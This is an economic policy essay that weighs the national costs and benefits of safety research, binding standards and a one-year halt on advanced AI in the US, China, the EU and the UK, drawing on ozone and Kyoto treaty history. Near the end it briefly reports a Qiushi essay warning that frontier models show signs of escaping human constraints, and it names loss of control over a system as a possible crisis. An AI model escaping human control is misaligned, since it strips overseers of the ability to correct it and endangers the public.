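The state has to remove more risk than this at home, because a share d of what it removes comes back through displacement. It needs to remove the break-even figure divided by 1 − d. With 90 percent displacement, that is 0.09 percentage points, ten times the break-even figure. With 99 percent, it is 0.9 points, or nearly a fifth of a total risk of 5 percent.

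If displacement is above 100 percent, the benefit is negative, so no catastrophe is bad enough to justify the measure, and a worse one strengthens the case against it. Suppose the state removes 0.1 points of risk at home and displacement is 120 percent. Total risk rises by 0.02 points, which costs Americans $680 billion on top of the $310 billion they spend. If the catastrophe would cost only $50 trillion, the extra risk costs them $10 billion.

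### Three kinds of restraint

The next table applies the formula to safety research, binding standards and a one-year halt. The low, middle and high cases assume total risks of 1, 5 and 10 percent, with half the risk in each case coming from American developers.

The research program costs $10 billion, the most that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI in their package. The low case uses the effectiveness in Jones's baseline. The middle and high cases start from Shulman and Thornley's two estimates of how much the whole $400 billion package would reduce risk, 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points, and credit research with a share of that reduction equal to its share of the spending. Half of each reduction comes from American developers. Foreign developers adopt none of the results in the low case, half in the middle case and all in the high case, so displacement is zero or negative.

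Standards remove a tenth of the risk from American developers. Economist Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* puts AI investment at about 1 percent of American GDP. If compliance takes a tenth of that investment, it costs $31 billion, which is the cost used in the high case. The middle case adds a delay of about three weeks, and the low case adds a delay of about ten weeks, both valued at the middle growth forecast from step four.

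The halt removes a tenth of the risk from American developers in the low case, a fifth in the middle case and half in the high case. In the low case, it costs $11 trillion in lost growth, $16.5 trillion in delayed medicine and $19 trillion in lost position. In the middle case, those costs are $5.1 trillion, $330 billion and $320 billion. In the high case, the halt costs $1.6 trillion in lost growth and $230 billion in lost position, and it does not delay medicine.

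For standards and the halt, displacement of 60 and 30 percent is close to the race model's results for equal rivals and a clear frontrunner, respectively. A clear frontrunner would also cause more than half the danger, so the high case probably understates the benefit. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Policy and case | r (points) | d | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
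| Research, low | 0.00006 | 0 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| Research, middle | 0.00125 | −0.5 | 64 | 10 | 54 |
| Research, high | 0.00625 | −1 | 425 | 10 | 415 |
| Standards, low | 0.05 | 0.9 | 170 | 1,000 | −830 |
| Standards, middle | 0.25 | 0.6 | 3,400 | 310 | 3,090 |
| Standards, high | 0.5 | 0.3 | 11,900 | 31 | 11,869 |
| Halt, low | 0.05 | 1.2 | −340 | 46,500 | −46,840 |
| Halt, middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6,800 | 5,750 | 1,050 |
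| Halt, high | 2.5 | 0.3 | 59,500 | 1,830 | 57,670 |

Every policy changes sign somewhere in the table. Acting alone on ozone did not, since it came out ahead even in EPA's harshest test.

Research comes closest to that result because the state can lose no more than the $10 billion it spends, unless the published results help a rival build dangerous systems faster. It fails in the low case mainly because Jones expects spending to reduce the risk very little. If the total risk were 5 percent instead of 1 percent and foreign developers adopted all the results, the same spending would be worth about $19 billion.

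In the low case for standards, changing only the risk removed, displacement or the cost to its middle value still leaves a loss, but changing any two of them produces a gain. Someone who opposes standards on cost-benefit grounds therefore has to be pessimistic about at least two of the three.

The gain in the middle case for the halt is the least secure in the table. It disappears if displacement is above 66 percent instead of 60, or if the benefits are half as large. A discount rate of 7 percent over ten years would roughly halve the benefits, and so would assuming that the catastrophe kills five ninths of the population, as in Shulman and Thornley's definition. The other five gains would remain even if the benefits were halved.

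The results also depend heavily on the assumption that everyone dies. If the same reductions in risk applied only to a catastrophe that cost $50 trillion, only the high case for standards would show a gain, about $144 billion. Smaller disasters are probably more likely, so a policy might lower their probability by more, but an analyst would need evidence for that.

### China

Estimates of the value of a statistical life in China vary by more than a factor of two. Yu (2025), in *Essays on the Value of Health Risks*, finds about $1.7 million from the extra pay in dangerous jobs but $0.75 million from what car buyers pay for anti-lock brakes. For a 65-year-old, Yu estimates about $100,000, based on the effect of medical spending on the death rate among old people.

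Surveys also give a range. *Estimating the value of a statistical life in China* (2023) reports 4.76 million yuan, or about $690,000, from 3,936 interviews in six cities in 2019. Yana Jin and coauthors found 5.54 million yuan, which EDF's *Why the value of reducing health risks in China is rising* converts to $1.58 million. The second estimate is 16 percent higher in yuan but more than twice as high in dollars, mostly because the exchange rates differ. EDF's conversion works out to about 3.5 yuan to the dollar, which roughly reflects what each currency buys at home, while the six-city study used the market rate of about 6.9. At the market rate, Jin's estimate would be about $800,000.

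A review of 19 Chinese surveys, *Valuing mortality risk reductions in a fast-developing society* (2025), finds that the answers depend mainly on people's income, the type of risk and how much the risk would fall. None of the estimates concerns the death of a whole population, which is also a weakness of the American ones.

At $1 million a life, 1.4 billion people give an L of $1,400 trillion, and one percentage point of risk is worth $14 trillion. China's GDP is about $19 trillion, so a measure that costs 1 percent of it breaks even at

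$190 billion ÷ $14 trillion per point = 0.014 percentage points

With $0.7 million a life the figure is 0.019 points, and with $1.7 million it is 0.008.

By this measure, China's case is only moderately weaker than the American one. The larger difference is that if China is behind, its restraint would reduce the risk of catastrophe much less. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a frontrunner that would win 90 percent of the time when both states race can cut the total chance of catastrophe from 15 to 5 percent by pausing alone. If the laggard pauses alone, the chance falls only to 14.6 percent, because the frontrunner was likely to win anyway. The laggard should pause alone only if a catastrophe would be at least about 17 times as bad as a safe win is good, while the frontrunner's threshold is about 1.

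The table for China assumes that Chinese developers cause a quarter of the danger instead of half. Displacement for standards and the halt is 70 percent in the middle case and 60 percent in the high case. The research budget is again $10 billion, and the other costs are the same shares of GDP as in the American table. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Policy and case | r (points) | d | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
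|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, low | 0.00003 | 0 | 0.4 | 10 | −10 |
| Research, middle | 0.00063 | −1.5 | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| Research, high | 0.00313 | −3 | 175 | 10 | 165 |
| Standards, low | 0.025 | 0.9 | 35 | 610 | −575 |
| Standards, middle | 0.125 | 0.7 | 525 | 190 | 335 |
| Standards, high | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1,400 | 19 | 1,381 |
| Halt, low | 0.025 | 1.2 | −70 | 28,500 | −28,570 |
| Halt, middle | 0.25 | 0.7 | 1,050 | 3,520 | −2,470 |
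| Halt, high | 1.25 | 0.6 | 7,000 | 1,120 | 5,880 |

Displacement for research is strongly negative because three quarters of the risk arises outside China. When foreign developers adopt all the results, they remove three points of risk abroad for each point that China removes at home.

On the middle assumptions, China would lose by halting alone, while the United States would gain slightly. Even if a life were valued at $1.7 million, the benefit to China would be only about half the cost. If China had caught up, so that its developers caused half of the danger and displacement was 60 percent, it would still lose about $720 billion.

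The Chinese government might not accept these inputs. If it fears American domination more than Americans fear Chinese domination, it would assign a larger loss to falling behind.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has about 450 million people and few frontier developers. *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, a chapter in a 2025 OECD report, puts the EU's value of a statistical life at $8.4 million. That makes L about $3,780 trillion, more than the American total. But if European developers cause only 2 percent of the danger, even a complete halt in Europe removes very little of it.

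The EU's cost of restraint is also hard to compare with the American cost. A rule for a handful of developers might cost only a few billion dollars, and European companies could keep using American models during a halt in Europe. The table therefore shows the most that each policy could cost, in billions of dollars, before it left the EU worse off. For standards and the halt, it assumes displacement of 80 percent in the middle case and 70 percent in the high case. The other assumptions are the same as before.

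| Policy | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 0.1 | 48 | 473 |
| Binding standards | 8 | 76 | 227 |
| One-year halt | None | 151 | 1,134 |

In the high case, the research is worth slightly more to Europeans than to Americans, although Europe has hardly any dangerous developers of its own. Europeans benefit almost entirely because foreign developers adopt the results. If no foreign developers did, the research would be worth about $9.5 billion to Europeans, less than the $10 billion it costs.

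Standards could also be worth much more than the table suggests if foreign companies had to meet them to sell in Europe and chose to sell one safer model everywhere rather than make a separate version for Europe. The EU would then reduce part of the risk from abroad.

The same calculation can be done for the United Kingdom, which has fewer people. With 69 million people valued at $7.1 million each, the OECD's average for its members, L is about $490 trillion. In the middle case, $10 billion of research would bring the country about $6 billion in benefits, less than the cost of funding it alone. In the high case, the benefits would be about $61 billion. Shulman and Thornley's suggestion that countries share the cost of measures too expensive for one of them is especially relevant to a country of this size.

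### Break-even by country

The next table compares measures that cost each country 1 percent of its GDP for one year. The last column shows how much risk the country would have to remove at home if displacement were 90 percent.

| Country and value per life | L ($ trillion) | Cost ($ billion) | Break-even fall in total risk (points) | Needed at home (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, $10 million | 3,400 | 310 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
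| United States, $14.1 million | 4,790 | 310 | 0.0065 | 0.065 |
| China, $0.7 million | 980 | 190 | 0.019 | 0.19 |
| China, $1 million | 1,400 | 190 | 0.014 | 0.14 |
| China, $1.7 million | 2,380 | 190 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| European Union, $8.4 million | 3,780 | 200 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| United Kingdom, $7.1 million | 490 | 40 | 0.008 | 0.08 |

If the total risk is 5 percent, the EU would have to eliminate half of its developers' risk to remove 0.05 points at home. The United States would have to eliminate less than 4 percent of its developers' risk to remove 0.09 points. So the EU would find its break-even figure much harder to reach, even though it is the lowest in the table.

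When the cost is a share of GDP, population has no effect on the break-even figure, because doubling the population doubles both the potential loss and the cost. The figure depends instead on the ratio of the value of a life to GDP per person. This ratio is about 110 in the first American row, 74 in the middle Chinese row and 190 for the EU. The EU's high ratio may be due more to the underlying studies than to how Europeans value their lives. The OECD notes that its estimates of the value of a life are nearly equal for the EU and the United States, although GDP per person is much higher in the United States, and suggests that factors missing from its data partly explain this.

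### Why the same risk gives different totals

Estimates of the value of a life rise with income because richer people can pay more. OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* puts the value at about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and between $7.1 million and $8.5 million in rich ones. OECD recommends scaling the value in proportion to GDP per person, which gives about $240,000 for Tanzania. If the value falls faster than income, as some studies of poorer countries suggest, Tanzania's figure is about $127,000.

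A catastrophe that killed a million people would therefore count as $10 trillion in the United States, $1 trillion in China and $0.24 trillion in Tanzania. These amounts measure what people could give up for safety, and they do not mean that a Tanzanian's life matters less. A national calculation can use them because the same people pay the costs and get the benefits. Adding countries together would give far more weight to deaths in rich countries. The OECD accepts that a common value may be better for a policy shared by several countries, such as one within the EU.

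The size of a country's economy matters when a measure costs a fixed amount of money. A research program that lowered total risk by 0.0125 points would be worth $425 billion to Americans but only about $2 billion to Tanzanians. If the program cost $10 billion, the United States would gain more than 40 times what it paid by funding it alone, while Tanzania would lose. Measures that cost a share of GDP do not put poor countries at this disadvantage, as long as the value of a life falls no faster than income.

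The calculation also depends on how exposed a country is to the harm. Sunstein suggests that some developing countries had little to gain from protecting the ozone layer because the extra skin cancers mainly threatened light-skinned people. Extinction would affect every country equally, but lesser AI disasters might not. An attack on computer networks would probably do less damage in a country that still ran its hospitals and power plants without them. If half as many of its people would die, L would halve and its break-even figure would double.

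### Checks on any such calculation

A total for a policy's benefits can mislead a reader who doesn't know what the author assumed would happen without the policy, as two estimates for the Montreal Protocol show. EPA put the benefits to Americans alone at $3,575 billion. Sunstein, building on a Canadian study, gives figures for the whole world that add up to only $1,131 billion. The world estimate stops in 2060 and counts 333,500 deaths avoided, at about $1 million each. EPA counted several million deaths avoided in the United States alone, some as late as 2165, and valued each at $3 million or more. For AI, a reader also needs to know what the author expects rivals and companies to do without the policy. If American developers would have slowed down voluntarily, a law requiring them to slow down removes less risk.

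A national calculation should count costs and benefits for the same people. Valuing all 8.2 billion people on Earth at $10 million each gives a loss of $82,000 trillion, 24 times the American figure. Comparing that loss with costs to Americans alone would make the break-even risk reduction 24 times too small. Costs in ordinary dollars also should not be compared with benefits in international dollars, which adjust for lower prices in poorer countries. The OECD's global average value per life is $2.7 million, while *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, by Pega, Momen and colleagues, puts it at 3.76 million international dollars.

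Jones's model does not include a rival, although he describes a prisoner's dilemma among AI companies in his interview with Gilson. Readers can therefore easily take his results as advice to one country. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) presents them as $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year "for the US alone". Even without the error in units described in step three, those amounts would be right for the United States only if American spending lowered the risk from every developer in the world. Lashkari objects that Jones treats safety spending as separate from the pace of AI development, when most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect that pace. Their cost then includes delayed growth as well as the safety budget.

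**How much of the risk can the state control?** In the middle case for standards, American standards lower a 5 percent risk by 0.1 percentage points, a benefit to the United States of $3.4 trillion. American developers account for half of the risk, the standards remove a tenth of that half, and increased risk from abroad offsets 60 percent of that reduction. Multiplying the full 5 percent risk by the American loss gives $170 trillion, so treating that figure as the benefit of restraint would overstate it fiftyfold.

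## From a national total to a government's decision

A government will not necessarily act on a correct total. Sunstein makes the best-known argument that such totals shape policy. He believes the United States led the world on ozone and rejected the Kyoto Protocol because of how the costs and benefits to Americans compared in each case. The ozone treaty was expected to bring large gains at low cost, while influential analyses of Kyoto predicted high costs and small gains.

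Sunstein thinks many citizens, companies and legislators had an informal sense of what the country stood to gain or lose, and he does not claim that every official relied on a formal calculation. But he also points to EPA's estimate that the United States would have gained even by acting alone. That estimate could have influenced the treaty only if EPA had made it in time.

### What officials had calculated before the treaty

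| Date | Document or decision | Policy assessed or adopted |
|---|---|---|
| May 8, 1987 | EPA's draft Senate testimony | Worldwide freeze and worldwide 50% cut |
| May 15, 1987 | Moore's memo for the Council of Economic Advisers | The treaty under negotiation |
| June 24, 1987 | Reagan approves the American position | The treaty under negotiation |
| September 16, 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol | Worldwide 50% cut in CFCs |
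| December 14, 1987 | EPA proposes its rule | The treaty's limits |
| August 1, 1988 | EPA's final analysis | Seven options, including the United States alone |

The draft testimony, in Reagan Library's *330* (2024), projected 2 million extra skin cancer deaths among Americans if no country limited CFCs. A worldwide freeze would avoid 1.8 million, and a worldwide 50 percent cut would avoid 1.9 million. The testimony, Moore's memo, and the background papers for a May 20 Cabinet meeting all lacked an estimate of what Americans would gain if other countries did nothing. An unpublished draft may have included that case, but these papers show no sign that it entered the debate. The favorable figure for acting alone appeared in the final analysis, more than ten months after the treaty.

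The timing is compatible with a narrower version of Sunstein's thesis, in which the treaty's expected benefits to Americans impressed officials. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later called the Council's study a major break in the internal debate. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* also gives economic arguments a significant role in the decision.

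The debate was bitter. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led a group of officials who wanted a weaker treaty. They questioned the science and opposed the second round of cuts, which the State Department and EPA supported and which would bring the total reduction to 50 percent. In a letter to Attorney General Edwin Meese, Secretary of State George Shultz warned against reopening the whole negotiation and asked to take the matter to the president. Meese replied that the rest of the Cabinet should be heard first.

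Reagan met the two sides on June 18 and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he chose the option the State Department and EPA favored on every disputed point. The National Security Archive calls his reason "something of a mystery". Benedick credited Shultz's personal intervention. The Archive thinks the Council's analysis must also have played a major role, and adds that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the administration's conservatives. The analysis probably helped the State Department and EPA win, but nobody can show that it was decisive.

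### Why the administration argued against acting alone

Before the treaty, officials repeatedly argued that American limits would be useless without foreign ones. In questions prepared for a March 1987 meeting, the Commerce Department wrote that unilateral action in the 1970s had not reduced CFC emissions and "would be no more successful" in 1987 (Reagan Library, *Stratospheric Ozone V (1 of 12)*, 2024). A memo for a May 20 meeting made the same point, and an accompanying fact sheet put the American share of world CFC use at only 27 percent (Reagan Library, *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone*).

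Even the economists who supported the treaty wrote that "The U.S. cannot protect the ozone layer by itself" in their talking points for the June meeting with Reagan (Council of Economic Advisers, *Domestic Policy Council with the President Stratospheric Ozone*, 1987). They expected unilateral limits to hurt American consumers and make American industry less competitive, while foreign producers got a free ride.

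EPA's later figures support the quoted sentence, since acting alone would mostly have delayed the loss. But they also show that the delay would have been worth far more to Americans than it cost. A unilateral calculation compares the benefits of American limits with their cost, whereas the officials were asking whether those limits would solve the problem.

A state that limits advanced AI alone cannot remove the danger if rivals build the technology anyway, but a partial reduction or a delay may still be worth having. Calling restraint pointless because of rivals is therefore a mistake, as it was with CFCs. The argument about rivals is stronger for AI than it was for CFCs, though, because one state's limits can displace development to other states.

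The Commerce Department's evidence was also weak. The United States had banned CFCs in nonessential aerosol sprays in 1978, and American aerosol production fell by nearly 95 percent, according to Sunstein. If world emissions did not fall, other uses and other countries may simply have made up the difference. To judge the ban, the department should have compared emissions with what they would have been without it.

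Acting alone still mattered in 1987 because the law might have required it. The Clean Air Act set a low threshold for action against substances that threatened the ozone layer. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued EPA to make it regulate, and a court had set a deadline for the agency's decision. In draft testimony of May 12, EPA's administrator, Lee Thomas, said that if the talks failed, the agency would consider acting alone or with like-minded countries. It would then look for measures with "maximum leverage" to bring other countries along.

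American companies therefore could not assume that they would escape regulation if the treaty failed. The likely alternative was rules that applied to them but not to their foreign competitors. This made the treaty more attractive to people who cared mainly about industry, and the State Department used the argument inside the administration. The threat of acting alone helped the treaty, even though no one had estimated the value of doing so.

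Even after the treaty was agreed, EPA avoided acting before other countries. The limits it proposed in December 1987 depended on international ratification. According to EPA's notice in the Federal Register (1987), the treaty needed at least 11 ratifications from members that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption. A spokesman for Senator John Chafee objected that a delay in ratification would leave the United States without controls, as the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reported.

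### Spray cans, senators and DuPont

The United States acted alone once, ten years before EPA finished its analysis. Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974, and American consumers then cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before any federal ban. Congress gave EPA power over ozone-depleting substances in 1977, and the ban followed a year later.

Sunstein argues that the public reacted so strongly because skin cancer and the loss of a shield around the planet are easy to picture, and because giving up spray cans took little sacrifice. These reasons roughly match the benefits and costs in a cost-benefit analysis, which supports his view that an informal judgment can do much of what a formal analysis does. But the judgment was not stable. In 1982, under a new administration, members of the American delegation to ozone talks said they would not have banned aerosols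 if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

From 1983 the United States asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban. This was an easy position to take because it would have protected Americans at almost no further cost to them. By 1987 Congress was pressing for a stronger one. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution that asked Reagan to seek an immediate freeze on ozone-depleting chemicals, an automatic cut of at least 50 percent and, eventually, their near-elimination.

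Industry's attitude had also changed. In the 1970s an executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told senators that the link between chlorine and ozone loss was "purely speculative". In 1986 DuPont endorsed an international freeze. Sunstein thinks that the company was worried about its reputation, that CFCs were not especially profitable, and that American producers expected to do better than foreign ones in the market for substitutes.

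EPA's draft testimony supports the last of these explanations. A panel of chemists and engineers told the agency that new chemicals were held back because there was no market for anything more expensive, and that only worldwide regulation would create one. DuPont's representative said the company could sell the coolant FC-134a for $2 to $4 a pound; CFC-12 sold for about 70 cents. Part of the higher price would cover higher production costs, but a treaty would still turn an uncompetitive product into one that customers had to buy.

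All these influences favored the same decision as the national total, so it is impossible to tell from the American decision which of them mattered most. Cases where a country's total and its largest producer's interests diverged provide more useful evidence.

### Britain and ICI

Britain was the most reluctant of the large Western countries. In February 1987 The New York Times reported from the talks in Vienna that West Germany was close to the American position and Britain was at the other extreme. The European Community was then the world's leading exporter of CFCs. Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, was one of the largest producers, and CFC exports earned Britain a good deal of foreign currency. Sunstein writes that ICI heavily influenced the British government.

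The interests of Britain's population as a whole do not easily explain its position. A worldwide treaty would have protected British people from skin cancer whatever happened to ICI's sales. The EPA estimated that the Protocol's benefits to Americans were about 170 times its costs to them. If the British ratio had been only a tenth as high, the benefits to Britain would still have been about 17 times the costs.

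British officials may not have known this, and they had some grounds for doubt while the science was unsettled. Sunstein allows that European governments may have misunderstood their own costs and benefits. But later events suggest that ICI's interests also mattered. ICI came to see commercial opportunities in substitutes, and by 1990 the European Community was pressing for an end to CFCs by 2000. The evidence on ozone had also become stronger by then, so the company's change of mind cannot have been the only cause.

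### Did countries cut CFCs out of self-interest?

Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, looked for evidence of self-interest in data on many countries. No country can keep the benefits of a thicker ozone layer to itself or use them up, so economists call ozone protection a pure public good. Murdoch and Sandler assumed that each government chose the cut in CFCs that suited it best, taking other countries' cuts as given. If every government does this, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

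The theory predicts that, among countries that value ozone protection equally, the size of the cut should rise in a straight line with national income. Murdoch and Sandler compared income with cuts in the late 1980s, using political and civil freedom and latitude to allow for differences in how much countries valued protection. The relationship was nearly a straight line, and became one when they left out unusual cases. Freedom also helped to explain the cuts, while latitude had a weaker effect. Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, had already suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

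The test does not fully support that conclusion. Rich countries used more CFCs, so if every country had cut by the same percentage, the cuts would also have risen with income. A treaty that required equal percentage cuts could produce this pattern as easily as self-interest could. Governments and companies also made these cuts while negotiating or preparing for the treaty, and Sunstein acknowledges that some cuts may have happened only because they expected binding limits.

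The data are also disputed. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, found that most of the emissions figures were estimates that filled gaps in the records. These estimates showed larger cuts than countries reported to the United Nations, and the estimation method may itself have created the link with income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that their dataset was the information available at the time, and that governments could respond only to that. This is a fair point about what officials believed, but it does not help much in establishing how far countries really cut emissions.

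Other economists reached different conclusions by different methods. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the Protocol had a real effect. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate*, studied which countries ratified the treaty and whether their decisions depended on one another. They rejected the hypothesis that countries were free riding, or leaving the effort to others.

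Together, the studies make it plausible that many countries had their own reasons to use fewer CFCs, but they do not show that those countries would have halved their use without a treaty.

Sunstein argues that a treaty was needed mostly because other countries had less to gain from acting alone than the United States did. He adds that a public promise sends a signal to a government's own citizens and to other states, and that some governments learned about the danger, or about the low cost of substitutes, only because they took part in the negotiations. A cost-benefit calculation for acting alone leaves out both the signal and the spread of information.

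### The objections from Kyoto

Sunstein's account of Kyoto has met more resistance. In *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, Daniel Magraw, a government official for most of the 1990s, says that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis played a strong role in American policy on the treaty, and that agencies with different legal duties and values bargained over each position. He attributes the rejection of Kyoto to politics, including a Congress opposed to regulation, the Bush administration's oil industry ties and dislike of international law, and bitter partisan conflict.

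Magraw's title comes from a White House ceremony in 2001. One of his staff asked President George W. Bush why he would not sign the Kyoto Protocol, and Bush reportedly answered, "It wouldn't be cool." Magraw heard the story from three people who were there, and their accounts of the exact words differ. He concedes that the reply might have meant the treaty would not work.

Magraw's experience is good evidence that officials did not base their decisions on a calculation. It is weaker evidence against the informal judgment that Sunstein describes, since a Congress opposed to regulation presumably thought that regulation cost too much. But almost any refusal can be explained by an informal sense that the costs were too high. Sunstein's thesis is more persuasive when it predicts which countries will support a treaty.

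*Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by Orszag and Dinan, lists the estimated damage from 2.5°C of warming as 0.45 percent of GDP for the United States, 0.22 percent for China, 2.83 percent for Europe and 4.93 percent for India. Russia would gain slightly. These figures allow a rough test of the thesis. European governments supported Kyoto and the American government did not, as the thesis predicts. But India had the most to lose from warming and still refused binding limits. Its low income helps to explain this, and so does the view, common among developing countries, that those who had caused the problem should act first. A national total that counts only damages and costs leaves out this concern for fairness.

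Peter Orszag, who then directed the Congressional Budget Office, and his adviser Terry Dinan accept that perceived national interest matters. But they object that these damage figures hide the main reason to act, because the figures turn an uncertain but enormous loss into a smaller certain one. They suggest that governments should think of restrictions as insurance against catastrophe.

The AI calculation has the opposite weakness, because nearly all of the benefit in step five comes from avoiding catastrophe. An official who considers catastrophe speculative can therefore dismiss the whole total. Insurance is still a useful comparison, as long as people remember that one state's limits may cover only part of the risk. If foreign developers cause half the danger, limits on domestic developers alone do not cover that half.

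The legal scholar Jonathan Adler raises a more general problem in *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a comment in The Volokh Conspiracy on a related paper by Sunstein. Governments often adopt policies that cost the nation more than they benefit it, because a few groups gain a lot and lobby hard while the losses are spread over everyone else. Trade policy offers many examples. The same pressure can block a policy that would benefit the nation, such as a carbon tax that replaced other taxes without slowing growth.

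### Who gains from AI and who carries the risk

Developers, their investors and their suppliers have the most to lose from restraint. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London research institute Chatham House, puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and reports that China's AI investment was expected to reach $98 billion in 2025. People who use AI also gain from better models, but each has much less at stake than a company whose whole business depends on its next release.

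The harms of AI are spread more widely. The International Monetary Fund, which Wilkinson and colleagues cite, expects AI eventually to affect almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide, though that figure includes jobs that AI improves. A catastrophe would harm everyone, including people who had never used AI.

The middle case for American safety standards in step five shows how lobbying can block a law whose national benefits exceed its costs. The standards lower each American's risk of death by 1 in 1,000, which is worth $10,000 a person, or $3.4 trillion in all. They cost $310 billion, of which $31 billion is compliance. If five companies shared the compliance cost equally, each would pay $6.2 billion. Each company would then break even if it spent $62 million on lobbying that lowered the law's chance of passing by one percentage point. Individual citizens have little reason to spend anything,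 because each has almost no chance of changing the outcome.

In Adler's trade example, each consumer loses too little to notice. A benefit of $10,000 is large, but nobody would see it, because if the standards worked, the harm would not occur. People who doubted the danger would then say that the law had been unnecessary. If legislators believed the benefit was only a tenth of the estimate, they would put it at $340 billion, barely more than the cost. If they believed it was a twentieth, the standards would look like a loss.

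Private companies also hold most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out. By contrast, DuPont could dispute the science on ozone, but it could not stop government scientists from measuring the atmosphere. A government that depends on AI developers for its estimate of the danger is relying on the companies that would bear the cost of restraint.

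These pressures probably work differently in China, where companies have no competitive national elections to influence. Developers there need the support of officials, who have their own reasons to want rapid progress. Wilkinson and colleagues say that both governments see AI as essential to their global position. Decision-makers in both countries may therefore value national power more than the average citizen does, which a calculation based on citizens' willingness to pay would miss.

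Public concern does not necessarily overcome such pressures. Most Americans in the poll mentioned in step one believed that AI poses risks to humanity. But people can agree with that statement without giving anything up, and a politician cannot tell from their agreement how much slower growth or how many lost services they would accept. Americans in the 1970s showed what they were willing to give up when they stopped buying spray cans. Giving up AI would be much harder for someone who uses it at work every day.

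### When politics favors a bad policy

Lobbying can also favor restraint. Some companies may want rules, and their support can make a policy look like a sensible compromise even when its national costs exceed its benefits.

A national total leaves out transfers between citizens, such as the extra money that CFC buyers would pay producers once supplies became scarce. These transfers may be what companies care about, and limits on AI could create them too. If a government stopped anyone from training stronger models, companies that already had strong ones would face less competition and might charge more for them. Costly safety tests could also keep small competitors out. Such rules might still be worthwhile, but large developers' support for them would not be evidence of that.

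The results that are easiest to show voters can be misleading. Under a policy like the monthly limit on risk in Gan's simulation, a government could truthfully report that its companies had become safer while the total risk rose. Most of the harm would come from abroad, so voters would be less likely to connect it with the limit.

Fear of a rival can similarly keep officials from noticing that a policy's national costs exceed its benefits. If they assume that losing the AI race would be a disaster, they may approve subsidies or relax safety rules without comparing the value of a lead with the costs.

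### What the two governments have accepted

On September 29, 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

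China's economic planning agency said on November 3, 2026, that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published the same month in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay is a sign that concern about loss of control has reached the party's official publications, but it does not commit the government to anything.

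None of these steps limits how powerful a model a company may build. They most closely resemble the binding standards in step five, but the American commitments are voluntary and the Chinese standards are still a plan. Teams and auditors cost little compared with training a frontier model, so companies had no strong reason to refuse.

A government would choose cheap safety measures if it had calculated that standards are worth their cost but a halt may not be. It would also choose them if it had made no calculation and only wanted to avoid a fight with its developers. The accord is therefore weak evidence that either government has weighed the risk. A limit that cost domestic companies a great deal would be much better evidence, as British support for deep cuts in CFCs would have been while ICI still opposed them.

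The commitments may have some value as signals. If outside auditors publish what they find, Chinese officials will learn something about how careful American companies are, and American officials would learn the same about Chinese companies from Chinese standards that foreigners could check. But Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. They also see little American interest in a binding agreement, because the United States can regulate its own companies whenever it wants and currently prefers to shield them.

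### Whether a crisis would change the decision

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse caused by AI, the misuse of autonomous weapons or the loss of control over a system. They do not want a crisis, but they argue that a visible disaster makes inaction damaging for leaders and weakens the groups that usually block change. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to international nuclear safety norms, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to stricter rules for banks.

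The ozone hole fits this pattern only in part. British scientists reported it in 1985, when European governments were still resisting an agreement, and it made the danger vivid to non-scientists. According to Sunstein, it transformed the politics of the negotiations. But it was a warning, not a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Governments adopted the treaty before most of the projected deaths could occur, so foresight mattered more than Wilkinson and colleagues' general account would suggest.

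The ozone hole also changed the politics, even though EPA left it out of its estimates. According to the Cabinet's background paper of May 1987, scientists had not established the hole's cause and did not know whether it had any meaning for the rest of the world. Leaders can therefore respond to a striking event before analysts know how to include it in their estimates. Whether that is encouraging or worrying depends on how good a guide the event is to the danger.

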